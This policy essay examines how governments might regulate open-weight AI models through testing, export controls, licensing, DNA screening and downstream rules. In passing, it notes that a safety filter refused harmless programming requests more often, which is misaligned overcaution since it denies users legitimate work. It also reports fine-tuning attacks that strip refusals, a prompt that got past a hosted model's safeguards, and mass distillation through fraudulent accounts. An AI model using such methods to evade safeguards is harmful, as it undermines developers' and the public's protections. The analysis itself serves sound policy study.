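Cloud companies and model hosts may have no way to stop someone from running a small model at home. But a government could have regulated the company that trained the model, which had an address, employees and a bank account, and held the only copies of the weights until it published them. Before then, the company could have tested the model, removed dangerous knowledge from it, or kept it private. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants one rule to affect every later user has to apply it to the developer before publication.

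Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Developers of large models need thousands of advanced processors, investors to pay for them, and customers to make the investment worthwhile. Governments can restrict access to any of these.

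This differs from the early internet, which had millions of publishers, and where governments did better to regulate the few intermediaries between publishers and readers. More than a hundred companies sell inference, but only a handful can train a model as strong as Kimi K3. Unfortunately for American regulators, most of the handful that publish their best weights are in China.

### Testing and staged release

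A company testing a hosted model can assume that its safeguards will be in place when people use it, but anyone testing a model for open release has to assume that some users will remove them and train the model further. OpenAI tested for this in August 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. Its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "high" level of risk in both areas. This was the right thing to test, but the result covers only the methods the researchers tried, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

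In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei proposed that governments require every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. MacCarthy also favours mandatory testing, regardless of a model's country of origin, in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Özcan and colleagues would use test results to decide how openly a developer could release a model.

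A developer whose model did badly could choose something between full publication and secrecy. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in the Wisconsin Law Review that developers can open a model's separate components to different degrees. The developer could, for example, publish its training methods and a smaller model while giving the full weights only to vetted researchers.

The industry letter of July 2026 assumed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts this, and also hopes that testing will settle it. Testing can settle only part of it, because tests can show whether a model helps a novice make a virus but not how quickly a country could make a vaccine.

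Developers can also release a model in stages and observe the effects of each release. In February 2019, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 and said it was withholding the largest for fear of misuse. By the time it released the largest in November, two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy, made with about $50,000 of computing. A delay works only until someone else builds a comparable model, though far fewer people could reproduce K3 today than could reproduce GPT-2 in 2019.

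Outsiders could also test K3 during its eleven days as a hosted model, though American officials had no authority to make Moonshot act on the results. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 was more useful because it gave selected security partners a head start on attackers.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Most models learn late in training to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge needed to answer is still in the weights, so a little further training can often bring the answers back. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues tried to prevent this by simulating such attacks during training, and reported safeguards that withstood thousands of steps of further training. Later that year Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack could defeat these safeguards.

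Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better than hiding it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards.

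That is a large improvement but still a modest barrier. A common rule of thumb for the computing that training takes is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

This attack takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single data-centre processor can do in less than a day. The attacker mainly lacks a large collection of the right text and the skill to use it. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool, so a person with the right documents could get help interpreting them.

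In modular training, the developer directs what the model learns from dangerous text into a designated group of weights and deletes that group before publication. One training run can then produce a full model for vetted customers and a reduced one for everybody else. In December 2025 Shilov and colleagues used a version of this method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed about seven times as many training steps to restore that knowledge as with a standard method that tries to erase it after training. Amodei describes newer work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising. But success with a small model trained on Wikipedia doesn't show that the method would work on a model the size of K3.

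These methods work better for biology than for hacking. Instructions for growing a pathogen appear in a fairly narrow set of documents, whereas finding a security flaw takes mostly the same skills as fixing one. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro, but a developer that removed everything useful to a hacker would have a much worse programming model to sell.

Users may also reject the safer model. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users complained about the results and kept using version 1.5, which they already had. Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for combining technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation by society, which seems sensible given how easily people can keep an older model.

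### What American and European law requires

The United States has no federal law requiring a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review that gives the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before its release. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the government can threaten immediate export controls on a company that declines.

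That threat works on American companies whose hosted models are worth billions of dollars. The review may not cover open weights at all. The scheme the White House presented in August left them out, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that the administration had still not published its framework and that nobody outside the administration could tell which models it covered.

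The White House Accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by American companies, does not fill the gap. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. The six include Meta and Nvidia, which have published open-weight models. But the commitments concern how the companies control themselves, and no Chinese developer is among the six.

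Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish weights. A similar law in New York takes effect in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models but partly exempts open ones. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare most of the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and customers. It still has to publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

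The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so by the rule of thumb, training it on about 16 trillion tokens would reach that threshold. Moonshot trained the earlier and smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 probably exceeds the threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*).

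The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could stop the developer from supplying K3 to Europeans but would not affect existing copies. The Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market, so the EU has the same kind of leverage over Moonshot that France had over Yahoo.

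Governments can also make developers pay for the harm their models cause. This leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who should know the model best. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, holds software makers liable for death, injury and certain other damage caused by defective products, including AI systems. Claimants don't have to prove negligence. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds a free model into a product it sells is still liable for the product.

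Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst harms. A developer worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, whether a disaster causes $20 billion in damage or $1 trillion. If a criminal had removed the model's safeguards, a court would have to decide how much of the blame belonged to the developer. Victims of a Chinese company's model would also need a court that could enforce its judgment against the company.

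### Export controls on weights and on access

Export controls let a government require a licence before a company sends something abroad. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the first American controls on model weights. They covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a memo by the law firm Perkins Coie. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that companies could not send these weights to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes, and could store them elsewhere only under strict security. The rule exempted models whose weights were public.

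Gomes calls this the "open-weight paradox" because a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign company but not to publish them for everyone. The exemption had some justification, since a licence requirement can't keep published files from anyone, and officials judged at the time that open models did more good than harm. But the rule gave the government no way to stop a developer from publishing the next, more dangerous model. The rule would not have covered K3 even if it had been American and closed, because K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

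The rule never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

A year later the same administration used export controls in a new way. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use while Mythos went to a few partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CompuServe had faced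 a similar problem in Germany in 1995.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models for testing.

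Officials got concessions from Anthropic within weeks because the company ran the models itself and was losing business every day. They could not have got the same concessions from a developer that had already published its weights. But the order may have kept little from attackers. Anthropic found in tests that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though the government's testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

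Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release of GLM-5.2 on 13 June as a deliberate response to the order. Z.ai could hardly have prepared a model release overnight, but it could use the news in its marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order made foreign customers distrust American models, and cite the growth in Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026. Their argument is plausible, but that growth began long before June and has other explanations, such as price.

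The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the order relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied to foreigners everywhere. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

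Export law restricts the "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable a question never sees its weights. The Commerce Department could reply that someone who asks enough questions can train a copy. But the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though a programmer can work backwards from it to something like its source code.

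Sending weights to a foreigner is much more clearly a release than answering a foreigner's questions, so the government has a stronger legal case against a developer that does it. But export rules generally do not apply to software that is already available to the public, which again favours a developer that publishes to everyone. The Commerce Department could change this by writing an exception for dangerous models, as it has for gun designs. That would close the gap Gomes describes, at least for American developers. An article in Just Security objects that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, and the models would no longer be open.

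### Whether weights are speech

A rule requiring American developers to get permission before publishing weights would face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. The closest precedents come from export controls on encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him. The government argued that Snuffle was a tool and not speech. According to Lawfare, the panel replied that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run. The panel did not say how useful code has to be before it stops counting as speech.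 It also objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for court review.

The ruling never became binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed the encryption rules before the court could decide again. Peter Junger, a law professor, had also wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protected source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that judges should also consider what code can do, and it sent the case back to a lower court because the rules had changed. In 2001 another appeals court upheld the order against *2600* over DeCSS. It accepted that the program was speech but held that the government could restrict what the program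 did.

Weights fit these cases badly. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers the way Junger's students could have read his programs, so weights are more like a compiled program than source code. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and developers publish them partly for that purpose. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) treats the distinction between what weights express and what they do as the centre of the problem. If courts followed the DeCSS ruling, a narrow restriction on models with proven dangerous abilities would have a reasonable chance of surviving, while a ban on every Chinese model would be harder to defend.

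*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court described these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. It ruled that a censor must decide quickly and, to stop a film from being shown, must go to court and prove that the First Amendment does not protect it.

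A licensing system for weights could follow the same pattern. Congress could define the dangerous abilities in advance and give testers 30 days, after which the developer could publish unless the government persuaded a judge to block the release. The June order against Anthropic had none of these features. The government sent it as a confidential letter, put it into effect at once and did not explain how Anthropic could get it lifted. A rule that followed *Freedman* would be slower and narrower, but more likely to last.

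### Pressure on developers in China

An American licence requirement would not bind Moonshot or Z.ai, so American officials have to rely on restricting what those companies need, which since October 2022 has mainly meant chips. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to build models stronger than America's. If he is right, restricting chips would weaken future Chinese models whether or not their developers publish them. Graylin and Rosenwasser answer that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions.

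Both could be right, since nobody knows how strong K3 would have been with unlimited chips. But the controls did not prevent a Chinese company from training a model within a few months of the best. They may even have encouraged open releases. Webster notes that a developer short of chips struggles to serve its customers while also training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model for those customers.

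Chinese developers have also rented restricted chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to the Washington research group CNAS. Cloud companies can spot a large training run much more easily than inference.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, also puts pressure on controls applied before publication, because it takes much less computing than training from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their models on its answers. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which means many of the accounts would have looked like ordinary customers. Providers can check identities more carefully and look for groups of accounts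 that behave alike, but both measures also inconvenience honest users.

Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones, but not past them. If so, stopping it would make open-weight models lag further behind without restricting anyone's right to publish. It is unclear how much of K3's ability came from distillation, and therefore how much the lag would grow.

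The United States could punish the companies directly with sanctions, which could freeze their American assets and forbid Americans to do business with them. Bessent raised the possibility in July and, according to Stout, warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". But Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". If courts counted weights as such materials, sanctions could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its hosted service but not from downloading K3 for free.

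Z.ai's case suggests that milder penalties achieve little. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the company on its export blacklist, which made it harder to buy American technology. Z.ai still went on to release GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

### What China does with its own power

China's government, unlike American officials, could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster writes that it "certainly has the ability" to do so, by legal or other means. He infers that the government did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk.

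Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must already pass a security assessment and register the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had cleared this process by the end of 2025, and they take this as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The count is good evidence that a state can process many applications, but weaker evidence that the reviews catch dangerous abilities, because the reviews deal largely with political content and with services inside China.

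On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls of their own. Their draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of controlled exports, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). It would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft as aimed at the strongest models. The draft would also prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

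AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese draft covers models deployed overseas but not access through a website, app or programming interface. The American order in June was almost the reverse.

| | Foreigners using a hosted model | Sending unpublished weights abroad | Publishing weights for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Not covered | Licence needed for the most powerful closed models | Exempt |
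| US order of June 2026 (lifted) | Licence needed for two Anthropic models | Licence needed for the same two | Did not arise |
| Chinese draft of October 2026 | Not covered | Licence needed, or export forbidden, for listed technology | Apparently covered, with registration in the meantime |

The Chinese approach fits open weights better, because it concentrates on the point where the developer loses control.

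It is too early to say that China is ending open releases. CNAS poses the idea as a question in the title *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* and calls the draft a sign of a "potential shift". *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, six days after the draft appeared, an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It may have cut hacking data because it expected the draft to become law, but it might have done so anyway.

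China has reasons to keep allowing open models. Webster says they bring Chinese companies attention, investment and cloud customers, and undercut expensive American rivals. Developers also objected when officials consulted them in July, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown, since the state already watches the platforms they would need to reach the public. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more likely cause. The registration system would let officials hold off on a ban and still act quickly if they changed their minds.

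### Whether the United States and China could agree

Rules in one country are of limited use if developers in the other keep publishing. Amodei says mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, and the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would harm China too. Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech gives this view some support. Xi encouraged open source but also called for better measures against loss of control, as Webster points out.

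The dispute over chips and distillation makes an agreement on joint testing harder to reach. American officials accuse Chinese developers of theft while trying to limit their computing power, and Chinese officials could easily see a proposal for joint testing as another attempt to hold China back. Each government would also worry that testers might learn too much about its country's best models.

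An agreement limited to publication would be easier to check than most arms-control agreements, because a country cannot publish a model to the world in secret, as it can train one. If both governments agreed to block the release of models that could help a novice make a pathogen, each could download the other country's new releases and test them. The tests would come too late to undo a violation, but the prospect of being caught would discourage one. The agreement would not cover models that either country's army kept for itself, which worry Amodei more than published ones do. It would also need to include any other country whose companies learned to train models that strong.

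## Controls at the point where the harm is done

If the United States and China never agree on what developers may publish, someone may eventually publish a model that is very useful to criminals. But most crimes require more than a model. A fraudster needs a bank to move the victim's money, and someone who wants to start an epidemic needs biological material. A government can regulate the bank or the supplier, and neither has to know whether the criminal used Kimi K3, a hosted model or no AI.

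Lawmakers and courts have often left a tool alone and acted on what people did with it. In 1984 the US Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for illegal copies made on its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. To stop websites from selling cigarettes to children, Congress passed a law in 2010 that banned most cigarettes from the US mail and required online sellers to have the buyer's age checked on delivery, but it did not regulate browsers. American law also caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50. Banks and shops bear most of the rest, so they have a strong reason to look for suspicious payments.

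### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A language model can only give advice about a pathogen, and a person who wants to act on that advice still needs physical material. Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that make it from a sequence the customer sends. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) describes how these companies can check orders. Software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The company also verifies who the customer is and whether the order fits the customer's work. Most orders pass without delay.

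DNA suppliers have mostly screened orders voluntarily, which puts those that screen at a disadvantage against competitors that skip the expense. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in calling for a legal requirement to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

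The White House issued a narrower policy on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the previous framework, the government relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A laboratory that breaks the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

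The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must refuse jobs that a verified screening service has not authorised, much as New York and California want 3D printers to refuse gun parts. Like the printer laws, the policy does not apply to machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall raised this problem, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old machines.

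The policy exempts private laboratories and companies without federal funding, and a later president could withdraw it. Congress is considering bills that would go further. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such conditions could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

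No EU law yet requires screening. The European Commission proposed requiring it in its Biotech Act in December 2025, and health ministers first debated the proposal in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering legislation.

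Nobody knows exactly how much of the market already screens orders. RAND cites a global list of 1,000 companies, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to, while the practices of the rest are largely unknown. Screening probably covers more of the market than these counts suggest, because five large companies account for 45% to 50% of worldwide gene synthesis revenue, and all of them belong to a consortium whose members promise to screen. The consortium has long claimed about 80% of the market, but that figure dates from 2009 and remains unverified. European suppliers also told RAND that they did not know which EU authority to contact about a suspicious order.

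RAND estimated the annual net benefit of three possible EU policies at €193 million for voluntary guidance, about €1.1 billion for a condition on research funding, and about €4.6 billion for a requirement on all suppliers. The new American policy most resembles the second. The third has a much larger benefit in RAND's model because a determined person would need more attempts to succeed, and each attempt could lead to detection. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts, which depend on guesses about very rare disasters. RAND received funding from Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening.

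Even the campaigners do not expect perfect coverage. Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) sets two targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second target applies only to suppliers that screen, meeting both would mean that about 72% of all suppliers screen well. That would stop many careless or poorly informed buyers and lower the chance that any one attempt succeeds (*p* in the earlier calculation of a single catastrophe). It would not be enough if a few skilled people could each cause a pandemic.

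AI may also make screening harder. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that screening orders against known threats becomes less reliable as AI helps people design sequences unlike anything in nature. Screening software will have to improve as the models do. Gronvall adds that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Customs inspection is another possible check. In *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, however, Atanda (2026) finds that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

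### Patching, monitoring and prosecution

A hacker with a model and an internet connection does not have to order anything from a supplier, so defence depends mostly on the organisations that hackers attack and the companies that make those organisations' software. They can repair flaws, watch their networks for intruders and separate important systems from the rest. Prosecution afterwards may fail if the attacker is abroad, as the Love Bug case showed.

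To repair a software flaw, the maker has to write a fix (a patch) and users have to install it. AI can greatly speed up writing patches, as it did for the defenders with early access to Claude Mythos. But attackers can also use AI and a published patch to attack users who haven't installed it yet, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiments showed.

Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to turn a patch into a working attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even though its own security is no worse than before. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to install the patch within 11 days.

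On current evidence, AI helps defenders most when one company controls the software and can update it quickly, and it helps attackers most against organisations that update slowly. It is not clear which effect is larger overall, because counts of the flaws defenders find do not measure how many break-ins they prevent, and experiments on prepared targets do not measure how often criminals succeed against real ones. Epoch AI's failed attacks on Chrome are encouraging, but most organisations do not have security staff like Google's.

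Software makers can reduce the attacker's advantage by keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, describes how Drupal's security team prepares a patch in private, then releases it with a public warning so that site owners can update at once. This is harder for software whose developers work in public, and users still have to install the patch.

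Governments can also encourage organisations to share what they know about attacks. In November 2026 the White House's AI task force recommended that regulators give companies at least 12 months of flexibility if they voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A company that fears a fine may otherwise keep quiet about a break-in that others could learn from. But too much leniency would give companies less reason to install patches promptly.

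### The Take It Down Act

A sexual deepfake does most of its damage when other people see it. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, therefore deals with publication. Under the Act, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, or to threaten to do so, whether the images are real photographs or realistic fakes. The maximum sentence for publishing an image is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

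The Act also requires websites and apps that mainly carry users' material to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. This duty took effect on 19 May 2026, after platforms had been given a year to prepare. A notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026) confirms that it covers deepfakes. The victim does not have to identify the person who made the image or the model that produced it.

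The FTC enforces the removal duty and can seek civil penalties. Newsroom America reported on 20 May, the day after the duty took effect, that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directed victims to a site where they can report platforms that miss the deadline. The large social networks have strong reasons to comply, but a foreign site with no business in the United States has much less to fear from the FTC.

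The Act does not stop anyone from making and keeping a sexual deepfake. It also does not apply to the models and apps that produce the images, and the removal duty excludes email. Victims have to discover an image before they can report it, and 48 hours is long enough for it to reach everyone in a school. Someone can also repost the image with a slight edit, which may require another request. The Act can shorten the time an image stays online, but it prevents people from posting one only to the extent that the criminal penalty deters them.

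The Act may also lead platforms to remove lawful material. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Boyle described this imbalance in the 1990s. A Senate committee approved a separate bill for reporting AI deepfakes in June, although some senators raised free speech concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

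Minnesota has tried to ban technology that "nudifies" people in pictures. In July 2026, xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), who condemns such apps, thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A ban on the tool could in principle prevent an image before anyone sees it, which a duty to remove images cannot do. But general image editors can produce the same pictures, so a ban has to separate harmful tools from ordinary ones. Removing specialised models from hosting sites, as Civitai did, avoids part of that problem.

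### Payments and phone calls

Fraudsters can use AI to write convincing messages or imitate a relative's voice, but they still have to get the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the receiving bank split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to find the accounts that fraudsters use. It can see those accounts much better than the victim can. Banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual to investigate.

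The reimbursement rule does not cover international payments or transfers of cryptocurrency, so fraudsters have a reason to ask for those. AI-generated identity documents may also make it easier to open accounts under false names. But a gang that can send a hundred times as many messages cannot necessarily open a hundred times as many accounts, and it loses money or time whenever a bank closes one.

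Phone companies can intervene earlier, before the victim has been deceived. Since 2021, large American carriers have had to attach a digital signature to internet-based calls that indicates how confident the carrier is that the caller may use the number shown. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Lingo Telecom had given these calls the highest confidence rating without properly checking the caller, and later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty. The calls were political, but the same check applies to calls made for financial fraud. The case shows that a signature is only as trustworthy as the company that issues it, and that regulators could penalise the carrier regardless of which software had produced the voice.

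Advertising is another point of control. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to act against ad-optimisation practices that may help scammers who impersonate businesses or government agencies, Newsroom America reported.

### Who should be responsible, and when that is too late

dri.es defends this approach with the principle that responsibility should follow control. The essay compares AI to driving. Car manufacturers have to meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and a bar can lose its own licence for breaking the rules on alcohol. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. With open-weight models, the developer would be responsible for testing and release, a company that builds a product would be responsible for what the model can access, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. For example, a company that uses a model to manage its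 website can require human approval before the model deletes anything.

Rules at the point of harm also keep working after a model's weights have spread. A DNA supplier can refuse an order designed with a model that its developer withdrew years ago. These rules help less when a malicious user runs a model at home and needs nothing from anyone else, because the only remaining deterrent is punishment.

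The essay accepts that a government may sometimes need to block a release, but only if two conditions hold. The model would have to make a catastrophe much easier to cause than existing tools do, and blocking it would have to reduce the danger meaningfully instead of sending people to another source. Its author had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model met the first condition, but thought one eventually would.

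Amodei fears that biology will meet it. In the statement Anthropic published that month, he worried that capable models might quickly turn viruses into weapons using "widely available materials", while defending against them would take years. If he is right about the materials, screening DNA orders would miss much of the danger. He is right that defence can be slow even when it goes well. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme he cites, began in May 2020, and regulators authorised its first vaccine that December, by which time COVID-19 had killed about 300,000 Americans.

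Astral Codex Ten argues that waiting is less dangerous, because governments prepare badly for disasters but react strongly to the first serious incident. It concludes that early restrictions are worth fighting for only when that reaction would come too late. It excludes hacking because the damage would be large but survivable, and governments would act long before the internet collapsed. It says the same is probably true of bioterrorism, because the median attack in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups killed no one, and AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. But it acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a large attack may come without a smaller one first to serve as a warning.

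The argument for controls at the point of harm is more persuasive for hacking than for biology, because organisations could quickly fix the flaw behind a serious cyberattack, while a vaccine might take months or years.

### How much control can sit downstream

Fraud allows the most control at the point of harm, because nearly all of it has to pass through companies that governments already regulate. Ordinary cyberattacks come next. Their targets can defend themselves whichever model the attacker uses, but there are millions of them and many are slow to update their software. For attacks that could shut down a power grid, governments have more reason to also want early warning and pre-release testing of models.

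Sexual deepfakes rank third because platforms can limit how far an image spreads but usually act only after someone has seen it. Preventing the images depends more on deterring the people who make them and removing the easiest tools.

Pandemic biology comes last of these four harms because a single dangerous order missed by screening could contribute to a disaster, even though DNA suppliers are a better chokepoint than anything available against hackers. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile whatever governments decide about open weights, but biology is also their strongest reason among the four to test a model before anyone can download it.

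## Who is stopped and who bears the cost

Every control on open-weight models costs something to people who mean no harm. If a government removed a model from Hugging Face because it could help someone make a pathogen, a bank that used the same model to sort its customers' letters would have to find another. Opponents of restrictions argue that honest users like the bank would bear nearly all the cost, because criminals would ignore the rule and keep the model. This selectivity objection has two premises:

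1. A rule on open-weight models changes the behaviour only of people who obey the law.
2. The people who would do serious harm with a model do not obey the law.

If both are true, the rule imposes a heavy burden and protects almost nobody. Astral Codex Ten gives the popular version of this argument, adapted from the American gun debate: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI".

### How a rule can affect people who break it

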